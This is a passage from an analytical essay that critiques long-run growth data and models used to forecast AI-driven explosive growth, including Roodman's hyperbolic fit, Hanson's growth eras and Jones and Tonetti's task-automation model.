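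Data like these can change a study's result. Guinnane reran a well-known analysis which had found that the potato raised population in Europe, Asia and Africa. The analysis had split the atlas's African regions into modern countries. When Guinnane left those countries out, he could no longer distinguish the potato's effect from zero.

World totals avoid that problem, because nobody has to split them up. Errors for individual countries should also partly cancel if they are independent, with an overestimate for Poland offsetting an underestimate for Burma. But McEvedy and Jones often gave countries they thought similar the same growth rate, so if they were wrong about one, they were probably wrong about the others in the same direction.

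The more serious problem for growth models is circularity. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for the year 1 by saying it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". An economist who fits such a curve to their figures will get a good fit because McEvedy and Jones already believed in 1978 that population grew this way. They also estimated some populations from the kind of economy they thought a place had, so those estimates aren't independent evidence about its economy.

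Interpolation makes this worse. Suppose a compiler has only two guesses, one for the year 1 and one for 1000, and fills in every decade between them at a constant growth rate. A statistician then has about a hundred observations, all exactly on an exponential curve, and the software will report almost no uncertainty. Roodman avoids HYDE's evenly spaced population estimates for this reason, although his own method of filling in incomes has a milder version of the same fault.

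DeLong's estimates of ancient incomes are circular in another way. He found that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of world population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84 according to an account of the method at Equitable Growth, an economics think tank. DeLong then used this relationship to estimate incomes before 1820 from Kremer's population growth figures, so any link a modeler finds between population growth and income in those estimates comes from DeLong's own formula. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when people were escaping subsistence, and may not hold for the millennia when they weren't. DeLong's method has incomes rising 22% between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison has them falling slightly.

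None of this necessarily favors explosive growth. Guinnane thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted their estimates to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If so, their figures would tend to hide an early acceleration rather than create one.

### What one wrong estimate does

Kremer's world totals, which DeLong repeats in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (2019), are about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 50 million in 1000 BCE and 170 million in the year 1. McEvedy and Jones put the total for 1000 CE about 100 million higher, at roughly 270 million. The average growth rate between two dates $T$ years apart is

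$$g = \frac{\ln(P_2/P_1)}{T},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two populations. The table keeps the first and last estimates fixed and changes only the one for the year 1, by a factor of 1.5 in each direction. Both alternatives are well inside HYDE's error range.

| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Annual growth, 1 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.087% |
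| 170 million (published) | 0.037% | 0.046% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.006% |

With the published figure for the year 1, growth speeds up a little after that year. With the lower figure, the growth rate more than doubles, and with the higher figure, growth nearly stops. Changing this figure moves the growth rates before and after the year 1 in opposite directions, so it has a large effect on the difference between them, which is what a model of accelerating growth is meant to explain.

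Errors in the estimates also distort growth rates more over shorter intervals. An error of a factor of 1.5 changes annual growth by 0.004 percentage points over ten thousand years, 0.04 points over a thousand and 0.8 points over fifty. Growth rates calculated over short intervals from guesses about ancient times therefore contain very little information. The choice of starting date can also determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. The published figures give growth of 0.12% a year from 1000 BCE to the year 1, and slower growth over the next thousand years.

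### Garfinkel's search for better evidence

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel looked for data that could show whether growth rose steadily before the modern era. He reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population data ending in 1700, his estimates of the growth exponent ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration. He puts little weight on this result because the data are too unreliable to either establish or rule out acceleration.

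Garfinkel also gathered archaeological studies that estimate population from radiocarbon dates rather than relying on McEvedy and Jones. More people leave more bones, charcoal and other datable remains, so archaeologists add up the dates from a region, correct for the loss of older material, and treat the total as a rough index of its population.

It looks much less smooth than the atlas. Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes a study by Stephen Shennan and colleagues that used more than 13,500 dates from 12 parts of Europe and found "dramatic oscillations" in population after farming arrived. Later work on early farmers in what is now Serbia, *Addressing the intensity of changes in the prehistoric population dynamics*, finds an initial burst of growth faster than the estimated average for the continent. Garfinkel found similar isolated surges elsewhere, which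 the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. He considers the best-grounded datasets at least weakly inconsistent with Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. (That is a growth exponent of 1, well above Roodman's estimate of 0.55.)

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who debated the findings with Garfinkel, accepts that population may have doubled about every 2,000 years on average before the year 1, in which case growth may have been no faster over the next 1,500 years. But he distrusts radiocarbon data as a measure of changes in growth, because a change in how people live also affects what they leave behind. For example, a village with permanent hearths may produce more charcoal than a band of foragers of the same size. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the data are almost useless for telling whether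 growth accelerated steadily or in sudden jumps.

Regional booms also don't rule out a smooth world total. If twelve regions boom at different times, their sum can rise fairly steadily. The radiocarbon evidence makes smooth growth *within* regions harder to believe, but it can't provide a world growth rate to replace the one in the atlas.

### DeLong's two versions of modern growth

Some of the apparent acceleration depends on how whoever compiles the data treats new products. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes to goods that didn't exist in 1800, which would mean there are roughly four times as many kinds of goods as before. In his preferred series, he therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without the adjustment for readers who disliked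 it. He named that series "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William Nordhaus, who had argued that standard statistics miss much of the benefit of new goods.

Suppose that output without the allowance grew 2% a year from 1800 to 2000, or 52-fold. With the allowance, it grew 210-fold, or 2.7% a year. Growth before 1800 stays the same because the allowance divides every figure up to 1800 by four. If growth was 0.3% a year in 1800, it became about seven times faster without the allowance and nine times faster with it.

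The steeper acceleration doesn't imply a higher growth exponent, because the exponent compares the rise in the growth rate with the rise in output, and the allowance increases both:

$$B = \frac{\ln(g_2/g_1)}{\ln(Y_2/Y_1)}$$

With 2% and 2.7% as the growth rates in 2000, this example gives an exponent of 0.48 without the allowance and 0.41 with it. Roodman's exponent also fell when he switched to DeLong's data, from 0.595 to 0.517 with both series ending in 2000. But the median date at which output becomes infinite moved earlier, from 2031 to 2022, a year that has now passed without this happening. The new-goods allowance isn't the only cause of the shift, since DeLong's estimates of ancient incomes also differ.

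Roodman objects to the allowance because people also got new and better products between 800 and 1800. An adjustment that begins in 1800 adds a jump in growth at the date when historians already expect one. Hanson's growth eras include that jump because he used DeLong's preferred series. Anyone who finds a sharp break around 1800 in that series should check whether it is as sharp in the ex-Nordhaus version, which omits the adjustment.

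### What survives without the old data

Growth was much slower in ancient times than it is today, and no plausible error in the data could change that. If output had always grown at 3% a year, the whole world would have produced about $11 in the year 1019. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that this continued a trend that was already thousands of years old.

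Christiano offers a less extreme version of the argument. Suppose that output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same growth rate, output would have risen about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but the published estimates imply a rise of roughly 50-fold. If the estimate for the year 1 is raised by half, these figures become about 1,200-fold and 75-fold, which are still far apart. The conclusion that growth accelerated some time before 1700 therefore looks fairly safe. But if the comparison stops at the year 1000, as in the table, the same revision is enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

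Supporters can also drop the ancient data and use an idea-based model with modern numbers. In Roodman's theoretical model, all the main inputs grow with output, and a parameter $\phi$ describes how existing technology affects the productivity of research. A negative $\phi$ means that ideas get harder to find. With his illustrative values for the other parameters, constant output is unstable as long as $\phi$ is above −9, so an upward push can set off accelerating growth. He calculates from US data for 1930 to 2015 that $\phi$ is about −3, which is above that threshold. But the model assumes that labor grows when output grows. This is no longer true of people, though it might be true of machines.

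Modern data can also weaken the case for accelerating growth. When Garfinkel used more recent data to estimate an important parameter in Kremer's model, he found that the model might no longer predict acceleration, depending on the estimation method. Setting aside the ancient data shifts the dispute from history to research productivity, which has better records.

Several claims about growth before 1500 depend on the old data: that it rose gradually, that larger populations were the reason, and that one growth exponent describes the last twelve thousand years. So does Davidson's date of 5000 BCE for growth of 0.03%. Christiano accepts that figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to use, but he counts changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 as only about a sixth of the evidence for continuous acceleration. The argument that cheap machines could replace workers and restart the feedback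 loop doesn't depend on the old data, and neither do the cost of an AI worker or the steady 2% growth of the richest countries since the late nineteenth century.

### Tracing, dropping and refitting

A reader checking a forecast should first trace its oldest figures back to actual evidence, not just to another table. Hanson replaced the oldest population estimates in DeLong's series with newer ones, including half a million people for the period from one million to 500,000 years BCE. Roodman checked that figure and found that the calculation behind it multiplied 34.5 million square kilometers by 0.28 people per square kilometer, which gives about 9.7 million people, not half a million. He wrote to the original author, who readily assumed that there was a mistake.

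The next check is to leave out the period with the weakest data. When Roodman dropped the three estimates from before 10,000 BCE, his growth exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.55 and the median date of infinite output moved from 2041 to 2047, so the forecast hardly changed. But the estimated chance of takeoff changed completely. One version of the model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off when the oldest data were included, while his preferred version made takeoff almost certain when the data started in 10,000 BCE.

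A more useful test for AI forecasts would be to refit the model without the data from before 1500. If the forecast stays the same, the earlier data weren't contributing much, and the forecaster shouldn't claim that ten thousand years of history support it. If the forecast changes a lot, it depends on guesses about economies before 1500.

Finally, the forecaster should refit the model with the errors included. Roodman multiplied his whole series by a factor based on HYDE's error ranges, which raised output in 10,000 BCE about 2.7-fold and left modern output nearly unchanged. The exponent rose to 0.62 and the median date moved to 2043. Dividing by the same factor gave an exponent of 0.49 and a median date of 2050. These results are fairly stable, although each shift in the exponent is slightly larger than its standard error of 0.05. But Roodman moved all the old figures in the same direction,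 and errors that change one estimate but not its neighbors distort growth rates most. A better test would draw each ancient population at random from its own error range, refit the model, repeat this a thousand times and report the spread of the results.

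## Checking how well the model fits

A curve can pass close to every data point and still be wrong. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. It matched the record well, but it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the plain-language companion to his paper.

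Roodman's model is the best to examine because he stated what kind of errors it should make and then checked whether it made them. Few others who have fitted curves to long-run output or population did either.

### Roodman's equation

Like other curve-fitting models, Roodman's starts from a rule that links the growth rate $g$ to world output $Y$:

$$g = sY^{B}$$

The constant $s$ sets the overall pace, and $B$ is the growth exponent. Roodman adds a small constant rate of decay, $\delta$, and random shocks:

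$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\,dW$$

The left side is the change in output over a very short time $dt$. The part in brackets is predictable. The last part is the shock, where $dW$ is a random draw, equally likely to be positive or negative, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. A plague or an invention changes the level of output from which all later growth starts, so shocks carry forward and compound. Roodman adapted this mathematics from models of interest rates and share prices.

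He then looked for the parameters that make the actual sequence of output figures most probable. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated a growth exponent of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He also tried the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true exponent, and its estimates were almost unbiased. This shows that the method works if the world follows the equation, but it doesn't test whether the world follows the equation.

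When Roodman ran the fitted model forward 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it may seem, because he had chosen the parameters to match the real history, and the simulated histories vary so much that even the middle percentiles span a wide range of output. Among twenty simulations that he plotted, one took off by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE.

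In Roodman's projections from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but that figure doesn't include the chance that the equation is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He thinks an infinity shows that a model is being used outside the range where it applies, and he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. In a related simulation where growth uses up natural resources, output takes off and then collapses to zero.

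### What the 2047 date implies about growth today

Without shocks or decay, anyone can check the date with a pocket calculator. As output grows, the rule $g = sY^B$ makes the growth rate rise too, and a little calculus shows that $1/g$ falls by exactly $B$ each year. Output becomes infinite when $1/g$ reaches zero, so the wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{B \times g}$$

At 3% growth, $1/g$ is 33.3. It falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero after about 61 years.

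Roodman's median date is 28 years after 2019. By the formula, a wait of 28 years requires growth in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. In his data, world output grew 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.9% in 2019. The date therefore implies that the world economy was already growing about twice as fast as it was.

This is only an approximation, but Roodman's published parameters confirm it. Putting 2019 output into his equation gives a growth rate of 7.1%, and without shocks output would become infinite in 25 years. The shocks account for the other three years. Even shocks that average zero slow a typical path, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves output 1% lower.

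The same calculation for earlier decades shows how the gap opened up.

| Start of period | Growth rate from Roodman's equation | Actual average growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010 (to 2019) | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation's growth rate rises in every row because output rises. Actual growth was highest in the 1960s and has been between 3% and 4% since 1970. The equation's rate is too low for the first three periods and too high for the last four, even though Roodman used these decades to fit it.

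### Errors that come in runs

If a model of this kind is right, its errors should look random. Each new observation falls at some percentile of the distribution the model predicted for it, and over many observations those percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. A high percentile should not make the next one more or less likely to be high.

The most informative version of this test predicts each date using only earlier data. Roodman fitted the model to output up to 1700 and predicted 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Under the model, a result at least that extreme in either direction has a probability of about 0.1, which isn't alarming by itself. But when he added the 1820 figure and predicted 1870, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, and the same happened for 1913. If the errors were independent, the probability of three results in a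 row that high would be 1 in 1,000. The probability of such a run somewhere among the 14 dates tested is nearer 1 in 100. All four results since 1990 were at low percentiles.

Long runs of errors in one direction suggest that the equation has the wrong shape. Random errors go in both directions, so they largely cancel out as data accumulate. When a model is too low for a century and then too high for several decades, something the equation leaves out is raising growth in the first period and holding it down in the second. More data won't fix that omission, and a projection from the end of the series starts with the latest error built in.

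Roodman's formal tests give the same result. In his preferred fit, the percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass the test of uniformity, though he warns that this may only be because the sample is small. They fail the test of independence, since errors so closely linked would arise by chance with a probability of 0.007.

To keep the mathematics solvable, Roodman tied the size of the shocks to the growth rate, and he warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been. His parameters imply that annual growth had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in 2019, up from about 5 in 1950. Growth should then miss its expected rate by more than one standard deviation in about one year in three. In his data, growth varied much less, staying between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year from 1951 to 2019. Such large shocks also make the model hard to refute, because a decade of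 growth at half the predicted rate still falls within its range.

Another warning is that the equation gives inconsistent dates for different series. Roodman also tried it on population, world income per person and income per person in France, though he cautioned that it suits these series less well. The median dates for infinity are 2175 for population, 2028 for world income per person and 2065 for France. Total output is population times income per person, so it can't stay finite until 2047 if world income per person becomes infinite in 2028. The fit for world income per person is especially poor. When simulations of that series start in 10,000 BCE, the median path reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

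None of this suggests that growth has always been constant. Roodman tested that too and found overwhelming evidence against it. But few people who doubt explosive growth believe that the economy grew at one rate for twelve thousand years, so ruling that out doesn't prove much.

### Whether the exponent is one or merely positive

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper had made the bolder claim that an economy's growth rate rises in direct proportion to its size. He assumed that for most of history extra output went into feeding more people, so income per person stayed near subsistence and population could stand in for the whole economy. One regression of population growth over each interval against population at its start gave an exponent of 1.03. Another, which stopped in 1960, just before world fertility fell, gave 1.22.

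Roodman's estimate for population is about half that, at 0.56. His model also lets shocks in one decade affect growth in the next, while Kremer's regression gives each interval a separate error, whatever its length. Others have read the record as Kremer did. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth rates in DeLong's series as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots how long output took to double and finds a nearly straight line pointing at the early twenty-first century, with a break in 1960.

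In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tests Kremer's version of the model, in which the exponent $B$ is 1. Roodman replied that this was the wrong test. The curve reaches infinity in finite time whenever $B$ is above zero, and evidence against a value of 1 isn't evidence against 0.55. Each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before when $B$ is 1, and about 68% as long when $B$ is 0.55, so in both cases the doubling times add up to a finite total.

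Roodman is right about that, but a forecast also needs a date, and the date depends on how far above zero the exponent is. At 3% growth, an exponent of 1 puts infinity 33 years away and an exponent of 0.1 puts it 333 years away. To get there from 2026 before 2100, the exponent has to be at least 0.45. Garfinkel's estimates from population data before 1700 ran from −0.2 to 0.5, so most of that range would mean either no acceleration or one too slow to matter this century. (The weakness of the ancient figures limits what either man can conclude from them.)

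### A few separate eras

Hanson's 2000 paper instead models world output as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Foraging dominates at first, then farming, then industry. The overall growth rate is nearly constant for a long time, then jumps when a faster-growing economy becomes large enough to dominate. If we are in the middle of the industrial era, the model predicts the steady growth seen since the Industrial Revolution.

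Christiano objected that such a model has more parameters, which nearly always improve the fit whether or not the model is true. Suppose an era's growth rate could have been any of ten values and only one of them fits the data. The data then support a model that leaves the rate open only about a tenth as strongly as one that specified the right value in advance. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb, penalizes this flexibility by requiring each extra parameter to make the data more probable by a factor of at least the square root of the number of observations.

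Roodman's model has four parameters. A model with three eras and random shocks has about six: three growth rates, two for the economies' relative sizes at the start, and one for the shocks. Roodman's million-year series has 38 observations, so the two extra parameters would have to make the data 38 times as probable to justify including them. This handicap disappears if the series starts in 10,000 BCE, because only farming and industry matter after that date, and a model with two eras has four parameters, the same as Roodman's.

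Christiano's other objection is stronger. He says that separate eras fit the data after 1500 terribly, and a rough calculation supports him. If the industrial economy had always grown 3.5% a year and made up all of world output in 1950, it would have produced only about $60 billion in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Farming at its earlier growth rate would have added a little over $300 billion. The total is about half of the $741 billion in Roodman's series. Growth had plainly sped up well before an industrial economy of that kind was large enough to explain it.

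Garfinkel answered that he never expected the change from farming to industry to look like two smooth curves added together. The change took centuries and spread unevenly. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have raised population largely independently of any long-run trend. World figures for 1500 to 1800 are still partly guesses. These historical points are reasonable, but they make the rival model vaguer. If the transition can take any shape, a statistician has to add parameters to describe it, and the model is again penalized for having more of them.

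The recent slowdown, by contrast, favors separate eras of growth. Christiano accepts that growth in recent decades is unlikely under continuous acceleration but ordinary under separate eras. Roodman has since said that he is open to growth having come in bursts. He objected that Garfinkel's and Hanson's work didn't state how large the errors should be, and without that nobody can say how improbable the data are under either account. For now, continuous acceleration fits the data better between 1500 and 1900, and separate eras fit better after 1960.

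Viewing growth as a series of eras still leaves open the possibility of an explosion. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson extrapolated from the earlier transitions and concluded that the world economy could enter a new era within a century, with output doubling about every two weeks. At 26 doublings a year, output would grow roughly 67-million-fold annually. Even what he called a "slow" new era, with a doubling every two years, would mean growth of 41% a year.

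Those numbers rest on two past transitions, to farming and to industry. Cold Takes describes an explosion this century as quite possible but acknowledges that there is no strong reason for eras to follow a regular pattern. Two transitions are too few to establish such a pattern, so Hanson's eras don't provide a reliable date for the next transition.

### Davidson's reasons for distrusting the dates

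Davidson studied the model closely while writing his own report and at first thought it deserved more weight than ordinary projections. He later came to think that its dates were too early, though he considers explosive growth quite likely if AI can replace workers.

His main reason is the gap between predicted and actual growth. The model calculates current growth from the size of the economy, without using the economy's recent growth rate as a separate input. Davidson gets a median prediction of 7% for 2020, but total output in the leading economies has been growing by about 2% a year, and output per person by much less than 7%. Going from 2% to 7% multiplies the growth rate by 3.5, and multiplying by 3.5 again gives about 24%. Measured in doublings of the growth rate, the forecast therefore starts halfway to an explosion. The half it skips is the slower one, since each doubling takes less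 time than the last.

Davidson adjusted the model so that it started from more realistic rates.

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2043 |
| 3.5% | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2110 or later |

The shortcut formula gives similar dates, about 2066 for a start at 3.5% and 2105 for a start at 2%. Davidson calls his adjustments hacky and doesn't claim they improve the model. They overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. He still gives them more weight than the original model for predicting the next few decades. A skeptic who accepts the 3.5% version still has to take seriously a model whose median is within this century.

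His second reason is that the model can't be used to predict when advanced AI will arrive. It assumes that extra output still leads to more people, so it can't show when AI might restore that link, which has broken. Some people have argued that history points to 30% growth by the 2040s, that only AI could cause it, and therefore that very capable AI must be coming by then. Davidson rejects this argument because he thinks the date of advanced AI has to be estimated from evidence about AI.

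Even after that, the old exponent might not apply. It reflects how quickly human populations grew and how much each additional person contributed to new ideas. Software can be copied in seconds, and research may get harder at a different rate when machines do it, so an AI-driven acceleration could be much faster or much slower than Roodman's curve. Davidson also points to models in which growth accelerates while population responds to output and levels off when population stops responding. These models can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the twentieth century, which Roodman's single equation can't.

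### Tests to ask for

A forecaster who fits a curve to history should state how large the errors are expected to be, in units readers can compare with experience. Otherwise, "the model fits well" means very little, because almost any curve fits if the errors can be arbitrarily large. Roodman stated his expected errors, so readers can work out that his model implies swings of 10 percentage points in annual growth.

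The model should also predict periods not used to fit it. Roodman's data stop in 2019, so later years provide a fresh test. With his parameters, the median path has world output about two-thirds higher in 2026 than in 2019, while growth of 3% a year would make it 23% higher. A rough calculation that ignores uncertainty about the parameters puts the chance of growth that slow or slower at about one in six under the model. Such a result would count mildly against the model and extend a run of low results that began in 1990.

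The model should be tested against rival models on the same periods, including some that a skeptic actually believes. A very simple rival assumes that the economy will grow as fast each decade as it did in the last. From the 1960s to the 2010s, that rule misses actual growth by an average of about 0.6 percentage points. The rates from Roodman's equation miss by about 1.5, even though it was fitted to the whole period. The simple rule would have failed badly in the early nineteenth century, and it can never predict an acceleration. Because it predicts the next decade well but the next century poorly, a forecaster should report results for both.

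Finally, the forecast should change little when new data arrive or when the forecaster makes a different reasonable choice about the old data. Roodman's preferred fit uses one figure per decade after 1950, on the fair argument that annual figures include short-term ups and downs that can hide a long-term trend. Including the annual figures lowers the exponent to 0.43 and the growth rate implied for 2019 to 4.4%, which is much closer to the actual rate, and moves the median date from 2047 to 2073.

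New data have moved the date as well. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, still 28 years away.

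## Testing whether AI can replace labor in every essential task

Unlike Roodman's curve, task-based models can show what happens when machines replace workers. In the standard version, total output $Y$ depends on how much of each task people or machines get done:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the amount done of task $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use $\sigma$% more of it relative to the rest.

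When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. Output falls to zero if any task stops completely, and it stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula works like the average speed of a car trip. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour and the other half instantly averages 60 miles an hour. The slow half is the weak link, which economists also call an O-ring, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

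### The gain from free tasks

Suppose AI makes some tasks free, so that firms can have as much of them as they want. In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to task $i$ is

$$s_i = \alpha_i \left(\frac{Y_i}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

and the shares add up to 1. With $\sigma$ below 1 the exponent is negative, so a task's term in the production function shrinks to zero as its quantity grows without limit. If the free tasks used to receive a share $s$ of all income, the sum inside the brackets falls to $1-s$ of its old value. Raising that to the outer power gives the gain in output:

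$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-s)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. If software became free, the country would be about 2% richer with an elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) of 0.5 and about 8% richer with an elasticity of 0.8. The elasticity matters much more when AI takes over a large part of the economy.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of income) | A third of income | Half of income | 95% of income |
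|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 5 times | 16 times | 160,000 times |

If half the economy's tasks become free, output doubles when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and rises sixteenfold when it is 0.8. Ordinary growth would double output within a generation anyway, but a sixteenfold rise is more than ten years of growth at 30% a year. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree about whether growth explodes, because they assume different values for this elasticity, which neither knows well.

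Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. They assume that cognitive work, defined as anything a person could do remotely with a computer, earns a third of all income. Making all of it free would then raise output by 19% (they print 18%). In another of Jones's calculations, free cognitive work replaces half of all inputs and output also rises by 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. That result requires an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

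Supporters should object that the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, so the people who used to do the free tasks contribute nothing afterward. In the cognitive-work example, labor earns two-thirds of income, and half of that goes to cognitive workers. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people in those jobs would double, and output would rise by about 48% rather than 19%.

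If machines and other inputs could move as well, the gain would be larger by another factor of $1/(1-s)$. This makes little difference for software, but for 95% of the economy it multiplies the gain by 20, turning the 3.6-fold rise in the table into about a 72-fold one. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain from incomplete automation no longer looks strange beside that. The true gain should lie somewhere in between, because a laid-off accountant can't immediately work as an electrician. Jones and Tonetti let workers move between tasks in their full model, so this criticism applies only to the simple formula, not their simulations.

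### Why cheap tasks lose their share of income

With $\sigma$ below 1, a task's share of income falls as machines get better at it, so growth depends increasingly on the tasks where productivity improves slowly. This is the Baumol effect that Riedel raised against Trammell, applied to tasks instead of consumer goods. In the extreme case, nearly all income goes to people doing the few remaining human tasks, and the economy grows only as fast as those people become more productive.

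Jones uses radiology to illustrate weak links within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

His main evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Jones and Tonetti say an elasticity below 1 predicts this kind of decline.

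The share of income paid to computers did fall, as an elasticity below one predicts, but the fall is surprisingly small. If the price of computing has fallen only tenfold since 2000 relative to other inputs, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut the share paid to a fixed set of computer tasks from 4.3% to about 0.9%. A fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.84, which is high enough for free cognitive work to multiply output several times. Jones and Tonetti could reply that firms kept giving computers new tasks, which pushed the share back up. That is plausible and consistent with how their model works. But the share then depends on both the elasticity and the pace of automation, so it can't determine the elasticity by itself.

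The other evidence comes from studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by giving whole tasks to machines, which makes replacing workers easier than replacing one task with another. On this evidence, an elasticity of 0.8 between tasks looks too high, but 0.5 is hard to rule out. However, all of these studies cover ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody has measured what firms do when a third of their tasks become free.

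### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to explain US growth since 1950. They split growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into a baseline and a gain from using machines:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times (\text{machine improvement} - \text{human improvement})$$

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The gain from machines counts only in proportion to $s_K$, the capital share. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are

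$$1.2\% \approx -0.1\% + 0.35 \times 3.6\%$$

which means that machines accounted for roughly all of the growth and people for none of it.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in an average year. When the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at anything. Jones and Tonetti calculate that this effect contributed 2.4 percentage points a year. They had only 2.3 points of growth to explain on the labor side, so the baseline came out slightly negative.

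If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, the baseline becomes 1.1% and machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, which nearly eliminates the main finding. Jones and Tonetti report this and plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the error. Repetition will show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but someone would have to check a sample of tasks against industrial records to find out whether they are right.

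They then estimate how much of the country's growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The March version puts the loss at 87%, because better machines would have kept making the same things cheaper until those things made up almost none of income. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". The 87% also depends on the elasticity. It is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, and a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

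Machines already do four-fifths of the tasks by ChatGPT's count, but they account for only 42% of income. Readers can therefore infer little about growth from a prediction that AI will automate 80% of tasks unless the forecaster also estimates how much of today's income those tasks earn.

### The simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, better machines lead to more automation and more output, and some of that output pays for research that improves the machines further. They choose the model's parameters to match the history above. They assume people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they say they chose by introspection.

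In the slower simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Jones's May 2026 slides, which update the March paper's figures, show income per person 4% above its old trend in 2040, 15% above it in 2060 and 38% above it in 2080. The 2060 figure was 19% in the January version and 13% in the March version, but these differences are too small to change the conclusion.

In the faster simulation, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", the whole economy behaves like the computer industry and growth reaches 13% in 2040. In the May slides, income is about three times its old trend by 2040 and more than 23 times by 2050.

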